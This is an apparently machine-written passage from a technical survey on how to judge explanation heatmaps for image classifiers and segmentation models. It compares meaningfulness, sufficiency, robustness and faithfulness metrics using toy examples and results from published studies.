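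No map was sufficient in any useful sense. Score-CAM was the only one with a higher IoU than the control that labels everything "building". (The paper's text gives Score-CAM a precision of 0.94 in this test, but its own table and the pixel counts give 0.29.)

The masked background probably caused much of the drop in performance. When only the pixels Grad-CAM selected were kept, the model labelled 73% of the non-building pixels "building", but only 55% of the real building pixels. This is worse than random guessing, which would label both at the same rate. The network might mistake a large blank area for a flat roof, though Hammoud and colleagues don't report what replaced the masked pixels.

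Another of their tests supports this interpretation. They kept every pixel annotated as building in addition to the highlighted pixels. With Grad-CAM's map, the model found 30,488 building pixels, only slightly more than the 28,948 it found without the extra pixels, and it still produced 108,607 false positives. Since all the buildings were fully visible, the maps' failure to highlight them can't explain this result. Either the model needs the surroundings to recognize a building or the blank areas disrupt its predictions.

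Hammoud and colleagues conclude that the surroundings are fundamental to the model's reasoning. That could be true, but the test can't rule out that the blank areas caused the result. The model doesn't label every blank pixel "building", though, since removing Score-CAM's pixels raised false positives only to 3,846. Running the model on a completely blank image, and repeating the test with blur instead of blanking, would help separate these two possibilities.

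The ranking of the methods is also uncertain because the highlighted areas weren't matched in size. All six maps used the same threshold, and Hammoud and colleagues don't report how much of the image each one highlighted. Removing a larger area tends to do more damage, and keeping a larger area tends to preserve more. Score-CAM ranked first because it showed this pattern, which may mean that it found the important pixels or only that it highlighted more pixels. Comparing each method's top 20% of pixels, with a random map of the same size as a control, could show which.

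### Flood maps learned from area counts

With a PiNet, the attribution map is part of the model, so the problem of copying the mask takes a different form. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a PiNet to estimate how much of a satellite image is under water and then evaluated its attribution map as a segmentation. With each training image, they gave the PiNet only the numbers of water pixels, dry pixels and pixels without valid data, not the location of the water.

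The baseline, called SegNet, learned from the label of every pixel. Both models used the same decoder design on top of a frozen encoder, Prithvi, which was pretrained on satellite images. The decoder gives each pixel a probability for each of the three classes. The PiNet estimates the water area by adding up the water probabilities over the image, so its map of these probabilities is an aligned explanation of the estimate.

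| Model | Water IoU | Water TDR | Error in water count | Dry-land IoU | Dry-land TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet (pixel labels) | 0.332 | 0.904 | 2,582 | 0.814 | 0.940 |
| PiNet (area counts) | 0.256 | 0.802 | 1,110 | 0.819 | 0.959 |

The PiNet's water map is worse, but its water count is much better. This is possible because missed pixels and wrongly included pixels can cancel out in a count. Map C from the toy example has four pixels, the same number as the cat, so its count is correct. But two of those pixels belong to the litter box, so its IoU with the cat is only 0.33. A map of the whole cat plus one background pixel would have an IoU of 0.80, but its count would be off by one.

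The detection rates suggest that the same thing happened with the floods. Suppose an image has 20,000 water pixels and 80,000 dry ones, and each model confuses these two classes only with each other. At the rates in the table, the SegNet would miss 1,920 water pixels and wrongly mark 4,800 dry ones as water, so its water count would be 2,880 too high. The PiNet would miss 3,960 and wrongly mark 3,280, so its count would be only 680 too low. The PiNet's IoU would still be lower, at 0.69 against the SegNet's 0.73.

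The PiNet was also trained to minimize the count error, while the SegNet was not. The formula that Lobet and Chiaromonte give for this error sums the errors of individual pixels, so they would not cancel, and training on it would require pixel labels. But Lobet and Chiaromonte describe the PiNet as learning only from counts, so the reported numbers are presumably differences between total areas.

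Even so, the result is impressive for a model that received no location labels. A TDR of 0.802 means it found most of the water, and on dry land it slightly outperformed the SegNet. Area estimates can be much easier to obtain than hand-drawn masks, so they could be a practical way to train a rough segmentation model.

Lobet and Chiaromonte also argue that precise training targets produce sharper maps, because these flood maps were sharper than those from their triangle classifiers. That comparison is weaker evidence, since the two experiments used different images and networks. A more convincing test would train the same PiNet twice on the same satellite images, once to detect whether there is any water and once to estimate its area.

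The flood experiment measured only meaningfulness. Lobet and Chiaromonte report no recursive predictions for this model, so its sufficiency and robustness remain unknown. A sufficiency test would keep only the marked water and run the PiNet again to estimate the area. It could have the same problem as the building test, because the PiNet might label the blanked pixels as water. It might instead label them as invalid data, which would not affect the water count.

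### Stability of segmentation explanations

A perturbation stability test normally discards any perturbed copy of the image that gets a different prediction. For segmentation, this rule would discard almost every copy, since even faint noise is likely to change the predicted labels of a few pixels near the boundary. A more practical rule is to keep copies whose predicted mask has a high IoU with the original mask, for example at least 0.95, and to explain the same set of pixels each time.

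Published tests are often less careful. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller (2024), in *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision*, changed the brightness of Cityscapes street scenes and compared four methods on cars and people. Their stability measure is the change in a map's average attribution, where 0 is best. They also measured how much of the annotated object each map marked strongly, with a score of at least 0.8 out of 1. These are the results for cars:

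| Method | Change in average attribution | Share of the car marked strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.043 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.194 | 0.929 |
| Feature ablation | 0.199 | 0.929 |

The plain gradient looks almost perfectly stable, but it marked practically none of the car. Its map is close to zero nearly everywhere, so the average can change very little. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller therefore rejected it in favor of Grad-CAM.

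Averages are also a poor measure of stability because they ignore position. If map H moved from the cat's head to two background pixels, its average would still be 2/16 and the measured change would be zero. Comparing the maps pixel by pixel would detect this change. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller don't report whether the segmentations changed with the brightness, so some of the instability of LIME and feature ablation could be a correct response to a different prediction.

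Deliberate attacks also work on explanation maps for segmentation models. Gipiškis (2025), in *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation*, altered images so that gradient maps showed an explanation the attacker had chosen. In one drone photograph, the attack made the map for "vegetation" look like the map for "person". Some attacked images had visible distortions near the corners that a careful viewer might notice. The attacks show that these maps can fail badly, but they don't measure how much the maps would change under ordinary camera noise.

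*Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) provides indirect evidence about noise by comparing maps for blood vessels in two datasets of medical scans. The highlighted areas were larger and varied more in size in IRCAD, the noisier dataset, than in Bullitt. The paper suggests noise as a possible cause, but IRCAD's vessels are also larger and more varied, which could produce the same pattern even if the maps were perfectly stable. Adding noise to the Bullitt scans and recomputing their maps would directly test whether noise has this effect.

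Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*. They tested attribution methods on two collections of everyday photographs, with three pretrained networks, and measured deletion, stability under small changes, running time and "off-target leakage", meaning attribution outside the target region.

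Leakage is a measure of meaningfulness, and it has the same weakness as other comparisons with a mask. If a network uses a bicycle to recognize its rider, a correct map must highlight the bicycle, which counts as leakage. A copy of the rider's predicted mask would have almost no leakage, even though it omits the bicycle.

Sakib and colleagues also propose a method that combines gradients with the effects of changing whole regions of the image. It consistently beat gradient-only methods on deletion and remained stable, but took longer to run. Some improvement on deletion is unsurprising because the method already measures what happens when regions change. More generally, they found that types of attribution method that do better on deletion tend to be less stable, a trade-off they could not see by looking at the maps.

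## When the criteria disagree

The three criteria rank the maps of the toy cat image differently. The table puts the earlier results side by side. A good map has a high detection score, a small drop in score when only its pixels remain, and a high IoU with the map recomputed after masking the litter box.

| Map | Detection score | Drop in score | IoU after masking the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (whole cat) | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
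| H (head) | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| C (head and litter box) | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| W (every pixel) | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Among P, H and C, P is the most meaningful, C the most sufficient and H the most robust. W scores perfectly on sufficiency and robustness only because it highlights everything.

Some disagreements like these reveal something about the model or the method. Others come from scores that are too unreliable to rank anything.

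### When the model relies on a shortcut

P and C swap ranks between the two criteria because the model gives the litter box more weight than the cat's body. If the formula gave 2 points to the body and none to the box, P would keep the full score of 2.5 and C would keep only 0.5. P would then rank above C on both criteria.

Lobet and Chiaromonte expect meaningfulness and sufficiency to conflict in both directions. A map computed after the prediction may highlight the cat when the model relied on the litter box, so it is meaningful but insufficient. A map that the model uses to make its prediction may be sufficient but highlight something spurious. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports both location scores and deletion and insertion scores, and treats the two types as complementary for much the same reason.

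Looking at the heatmap doesn't resolve the conflict, because a strange heatmap may mean that the heatmap is inaccurate or that the model is flawed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a sensible-looking heatmap is ambiguous too, because an inaccurate heatmap of a flawed model may happen to cover the right object.

Two measurements can separate these cases, and Jaheen used both on mammograms. The lesion-filling check described earlier tests how much the classifier relies on the lesion. Symmetric relevance gain tests the map by measuring how much more the score drops after removing the highest-ranked pixels than after removing the lowest-ranked ones, averaged over five amounts between 1% and 20% of the breast. An uninformative map scores 0.

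If the classifier relies heavily on the lesion but the gain is near zero, the map is probably wrong. If the classifier hardly relies on the lesion but the gain is high, the map is probably right and the problem is in the classifier.

### Small sets leave little margin

A search for the smallest sufficient set discards every pixel that isn't needed to keep the prediction, so the remaining score may be barely high enough. H keeps the label "cat" with a score of 0.5. If the photograph also contained a dog bowl that lowered the score by 1, H would still pass on its own, but with the bowl visible the score would be −0.5 and the label would change. C would fall from 2.5 to 1.5 and keep the label. In a real case, the label of the ladybug photograph changed to "newt" when a few more pixels were visible.

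Small sets can also make the map unstable. In the toy image, the head is one minimal sufficient set, and the body with the litter box is another. The two sets share no pixels. If faint noise changes which one a search finds first, the old and new maps have an IoU of 0, even though each correctly shows a sufficient set. Highlighting all six pixels would make the map stable, but the set would no longer be minimal.

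### Stable maps of unstable models

Robustness can also conflict with accuracy about the model. In the earlier example, the score equals the larger of two pixel values, a = 0.501 and b = 0.500. The gradient map marks only a, while SmoothGrad would mark both about equally. SmoothGrad's map is much more stable, and it is right about nearby images, in which either pixel may be the larger one. But it is wrong about this exact image, because a tiny change to b has no effect on the score.

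Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that one version of this conflict is unavoidable. If features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can simultaneously be faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning it orders every pair of features. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

If the head and body of a cat always appear together in the training photographs, one training run may produce a network that relies more on the head, and another an equally accurate network that relies more on the body. A faithful ranking puts the head first for one network and the body first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both networks, and a complete ranking has to place one part above the other, so no ranking method can be faithful, stable and complete in this case.

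In gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, the attribution of the favoured feature is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 this ratio is 5.3, even though the features are interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and the order of interchangeable features can flip in half of all retrainings.

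The proposed solution is to average the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models, which brings the flip rate below 1%, and to report interchangeable features as tied. This gives up completeness, and because it describes a group of models, it is little help to an engineer who has to fix one particular network.

The experiments mostly use tabular data. The theorem concerns retraining, so it doesn't rule out a map that is faithful to one fixed network and also resists noise. But features in photographs are normally correlated, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. This correlation may be why the small pixel sets of Carter and colleagues transferred poorly between two networks with different starting weights.

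For fixed networks, there is some experimental evidence in the trade-off between deletion and stability that Sakib and colleagues found in their segmentation benchmark.

### From a pattern of scores to the next test

The table lists likely causes of common patterns. "High" and "low" are relative to control maps of the same size, such as random ones.

| Meaningful | Sufficient | Robust | Likely cause | Next test |
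|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | The model relies on a shortcut and the map shows it | Fill in the highlighted area outside the reference, and compare the drop with similar areas elsewhere |
| Low | Perfect | Perfect | The map highlights most of the image | Compare methods at equal area |
| High | Low | High | The model relies on something other than the object, or blanked surroundings disrupt it | Fill in only the object, then repeat the keep-only test with other replacement values |
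| High | High | Low | The method needs context to find the object, or the model is unstable near this image | Hide parts of the object with and without the context, and check how noise affects the target score |
| Low | High | Low | The search found one of several small sufficient sets | Repeat the search, and reveal random pixels outside the set |
| Low | Low | High | The map follows the image and not the model | Randomize the network's weights, and score an edge detector |
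| Low | Low | Low | The map is close to random, or the tests are unreliable | Repeat the tests on other images |
| High | High | High | The map is accurate and the model sound, or a segmentation map copies the predicted mask | For segmentation, keep the object visible and test which context matters |

Criteria can disagree for several reasons at once. For example, a network may rely on a shortcut and also react badly to blanked pixels. A follow-up test is therefore more informative than the pattern of disagreement.

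### Are the scores reliable?

A pattern means little if the scores would come out differently on another set of images. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, were early to check this, using statistics that psychologists use to assess their tests. They applied four attribution methods and an edge detector to a small network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the five methods, and measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

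α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than by chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for a deletion test that replaced 100 pixels with the dataset's average. Without the edge detector, which did consistently badly on that test, alpha fell to 0.37. When random colours replaced the pixels, alpha was 0.13.

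The order of removal mattered even more. Removing the most relevant pixels first favoured SHAP or gradient times input, depending on the replacement. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the layers, scored best. Tomsett and colleagues attribute part of this reversal to the replacement. Setting the pixels along an edge to the average colour leaves the edge visible, so a method that highlights edges scores badly when those pixels are replaced first. It scores well when they are replaced last, because the plain areas replaced first contain little information.

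A low alpha means that the method with the best average score may be a poor choice for the next image. Average scores can still be precise when alpha is low, and with 10,000 images these were very precise. The low alpha might also reflect real differences between images, if one method suits pictures of frogs and another suits trucks. Tomsett and colleagues tested a single network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

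*On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) compares eight explanation methods on ImageNet. The table shows four of them on ResNet-50, along with blurred versions of two. The paper computes average drop by multiplying the image by the map, much as in a recursive prediction.

| Map | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Average drop (low is good) | Pointing game (high is good) |
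|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 14% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 15% | 86% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 97% | 82% |
| Integrated gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 45% | 82% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 97% | 89% |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 49% | 89% |

Integrated gradients had the best deletion score of the eight methods and the second-worst insertion score. Across all eight, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.62, so methods that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other.

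Vandersmissen and Oramas also correlated the scores across images, separately for each method, and found correlations between −0.64 and −0.72. They conclude that insertion and deletion define a good explanation in opposing ways. The correlations across images are weaker evidence for this than they look, because when the model is very confident about an image, both curves tend to be high, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score whatever the map highlights.

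The blurring experiment is more convincing. Blurring adds no information about the model, yet it halved the average drop, improved insertion and worsened deletion. Smooth maps keep connected regions that a convolutional network can recognize, while scattered pixels do more damage when removed. Much of the conflict between the tests therefore comes from the texture of the maps. The pointing game score hardly changed and was almost uncorrelated with most of the other scores.

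The largest comparison is LATEC, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, on images, 3D scans and point clouds. Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics for the same criterion agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. For four methods, including Occlusion and Score-CAM, the metrics did so in only about 27% of cases on images. For three others, including Expected Gradients, they did so in a large majority of cases. Disagreement depended much more on the attribution method than on the network or dataset.

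The metrics may still have been better than random in the remaining 73% of cases, because each test used so few of them (between 3 and 11) that it could easily miss moderate agreement.

Agreement between metrics isn't proof of quality either. LATEC's three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but all three rated Grad-CAM and similar maps as complex, although people see these maps as simple and well localized. Klein and colleagues suspect a shared flaw, since all three treat each pixel separately and ignore whether the highlighted pixels are adjacent.

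A metric that doesn't distinguish between explanation methods will appear to disagree with other metrics. *DocXEval* (2026) evaluated explanations for models that process documents and found that sufficiency correlated strongly with several other faithfulness metrics, while infidelity correlated with none. But infidelity also failed to separate the explanation methods, so its rankings may have been mostly noise.

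According to a formula from psychometrics, random error limits the expected correlation between two scores to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both scores have a reliability of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 even when they measure the same thing. A tester can estimate a metric's reliability by splitting the images into two halves and comparing the metric's rankings on each half. If the two rankings disagree, the metric's unreliability is enough to explain its disagreement with another metric.

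### Three tests of faithfulness

Some disagreements would remain even with perfect measurements. Shanklin and colleagues show this with three tests of faithfulness. Let s(x) be the target score of the original input, φ the attributions and R the highlighted features.

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(R removed)

infidelity = average over changes I of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

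Lower values are better for sufficiency and infidelity, and higher values are better for comprehensiveness. In the infidelity formula, φ · I is the change in score that the attributions predict, and the square brackets contain the actual change.

The proof uses a model with four features and a full score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The two tests that need a set of features use the two features with the highest attributions.

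| Attributions | Highlighted features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on a different test, so any two tests rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But features 1 and 2 score only 1 out of 20 on their own, because feature 1 matters mainly in combination with the others.

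Interactions between features cause this conflict. The toy cat model has no interactions because it adds up separate parts, and the maps highlight whole parts. Removing the highlighted pixels lowers the score by 4 for P, 3 for H, 5 for C and 6 for W. For each map, this drop and the drop in the keep-only test therefore add up to 6, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness have to give the same ranking.

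A map with one pixel from each of the three parts is an exception to the pattern, because a part adds to the score only when both of its pixels are present. Keeping only these three pixels lowers the score by 6, and so does removing them. Both drops are 3 for H, so this map is better than H on comprehensiveness, where a larger drop is better, but worse on sufficiency, where a smaller drop is better.

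Shanklin and colleagues describe each test as a combination of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published tests in this form. Some, like infidelity, check whether the attributions predict changes in the score. Others, like comprehensiveness and deletion, check whether the score depends on the highlighted features. The rest, like sufficiency and insertion, check whether the highlighted features support the prediction on their own.

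Tests of faithfulness might disagree because researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because they measure the same quantity with different errors, or because they test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues consider all three reasons and argue that the last fits best. A heatmap doesn't come with a stated claim, so it could mean that the prediction depends on the bright pixels, that those pixels are enough for the prediction, or that each pixel's score predicts the effect of changing it. The same heatmap can be right about only some of these.

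This account of the three formulas is convincing, but it doesn't justify every disagreement. The choice between replacing pixels with black and replacing them with blur can also change which method scores best, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether such choices define a different claim or only introduce error. The black patches in the breast MRI study seem to be a clear case of error.

Three kinds of reasons have been proposed for choosing a test. Explanatory reasons concern the form of the explanation and what it explains, institutional reasons come from the rules that apply, and normative reasons come from the purpose the explanation serves.

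### Choosing tests for a purpose

A developer looking for shortcuts wants to know what the prediction depends on, so comprehensiveness fits better than sufficiency. H passes a sufficiency test that checks only the label, even though it omits the litter box. The developer should also measure the score, since masking the box lowers the toy score without changing the label. A low detection score is useful here because it shows where to look. An inaccurate map could lead the developer to fix the wrong thing, so it is worth filling in the suspicious region before changing the training data.

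A clinician, in Shanklin and colleagues' example, uses the explanation to judge whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. This requires an accurate map first. Only then does its overlap with the lesion say anything about the model. Poolpol and colleagues warn against confusing the two, and their breast MRI results show why. Most of the class-specific methods located the lesion in malignant cases, yet their insertion areas ranged from 0.525 for Grad-SAM to 0.637 for Grad-CAM, against 0.505 for random maps. Grad-SAM's confidence interval overlapped with the random one. (These areas are averages over all three classes, so they don't describe the malignant cases alone.)

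A clinician who looks only at the brightest region needs the top of the ranking to be right, so the start of the deletion curve matters more than the whole curve. Over the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117, too close to separate the two methods. If an accurate map highlights a marker beside the lesion, the clinician should trust the diagnosis less. Switching to a method with more plausible maps would hide the model's reliance on the marker.

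Shanklin and colleagues use credit applications as their example of auditing a decision. A US lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors.

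Suppose a short credit history and high credit utilization together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to history and utilization, so a notice with the top two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. The table compares the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of three possible notices, calculated from these numbers.

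| Reasons in the notice | Shapley total | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Late payments and utilization | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| History and utilization | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

Sufficiency gives the same result as the Shapley method, while comprehensiveness selects utilization. If the notice is meant to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances, comprehensiveness is the better criterion, because correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the score by 4. But looking at single corrections can fail too. If either factor alone were enough to trigger the whole penalty, correcting just one would not change the score, and neither would appear important.

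Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat such interactions. They argue more firmly that the reference profile should be someone near the approval threshold, not an ideal customer, because the notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them. An audit also needs explanations that stay stable when the model is retrained because, by Caraker and colleagues' argument, two equally accurate models could produce different principal reasons for the same applicant.

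### One score or several

A single score makes it easier to choose a method, and Guo and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that one standard could be enough. They prove that an ideal map, if it exists, is optimal on ten faithfulness metrics, including deletion, insertion and a correlation-based version of infidelity. The map's attributions must match the effects of removal for every possible set of features, so that removing a set with a larger total attribution never has a smaller effect.

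Such a map often can't exist. In Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model, removing feature 1 has more effect than removing feature 3, and removing feature 2 has more effect than removing feature 4, so the ideal map would have to give features 1 and 2 a larger total than features 3 and 4. But removing 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 14, while removing 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19.

Guo and colleagues train a network, DeepFaith, to approximate the ideal map. Among 15 methods, it had the best average rank over the ten metrics on all six image tasks. Its average rank ranged from 2.9 to 4.4, where 1 would mean it came first on every metric. They used the same ten metrics to select its training examples, which probably improved its ranks.

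Combining different criteria into one score is harder to defend. One simple formula for the toy image averages the detection score, the share of the model's score that the map keeps, and the IoU after masking the box. W, the map with no information, ranks first with 0.67, ahead of P with 0.64, H with 0.55 and C with 0.54. If the formula uses the share of probability instead of the share of score, P ranks first with 0.78 and W drops to third.

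Multiplying the three numbers would eliminate W, whose detection score is 0. But it would also give 0 to a perfectly accurate map of a model that relied only on the litter box, which is the map a developer would most want to see.

As a compromise, Klein and colleagues propose ranking the methods separately on each metric, then reporting the mean and standard deviation of each method's ranks, so readers can see when a middling average comes from a very good rank and a very bad one. This works well within a criterion, where the metrics are at least meant to measure the same property. Sarpong and Commey also recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

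Results for different criteria are more useful when reported separately. Someone who has to pick one map can choose the criterion that fits the purpose, set minimum standards for the other properties, and rank the maps that meet those standards by the chosen criterion. With a limit of four highlighted pixels, P is the best choice for outlining the cat and C for finding out what the model uses.
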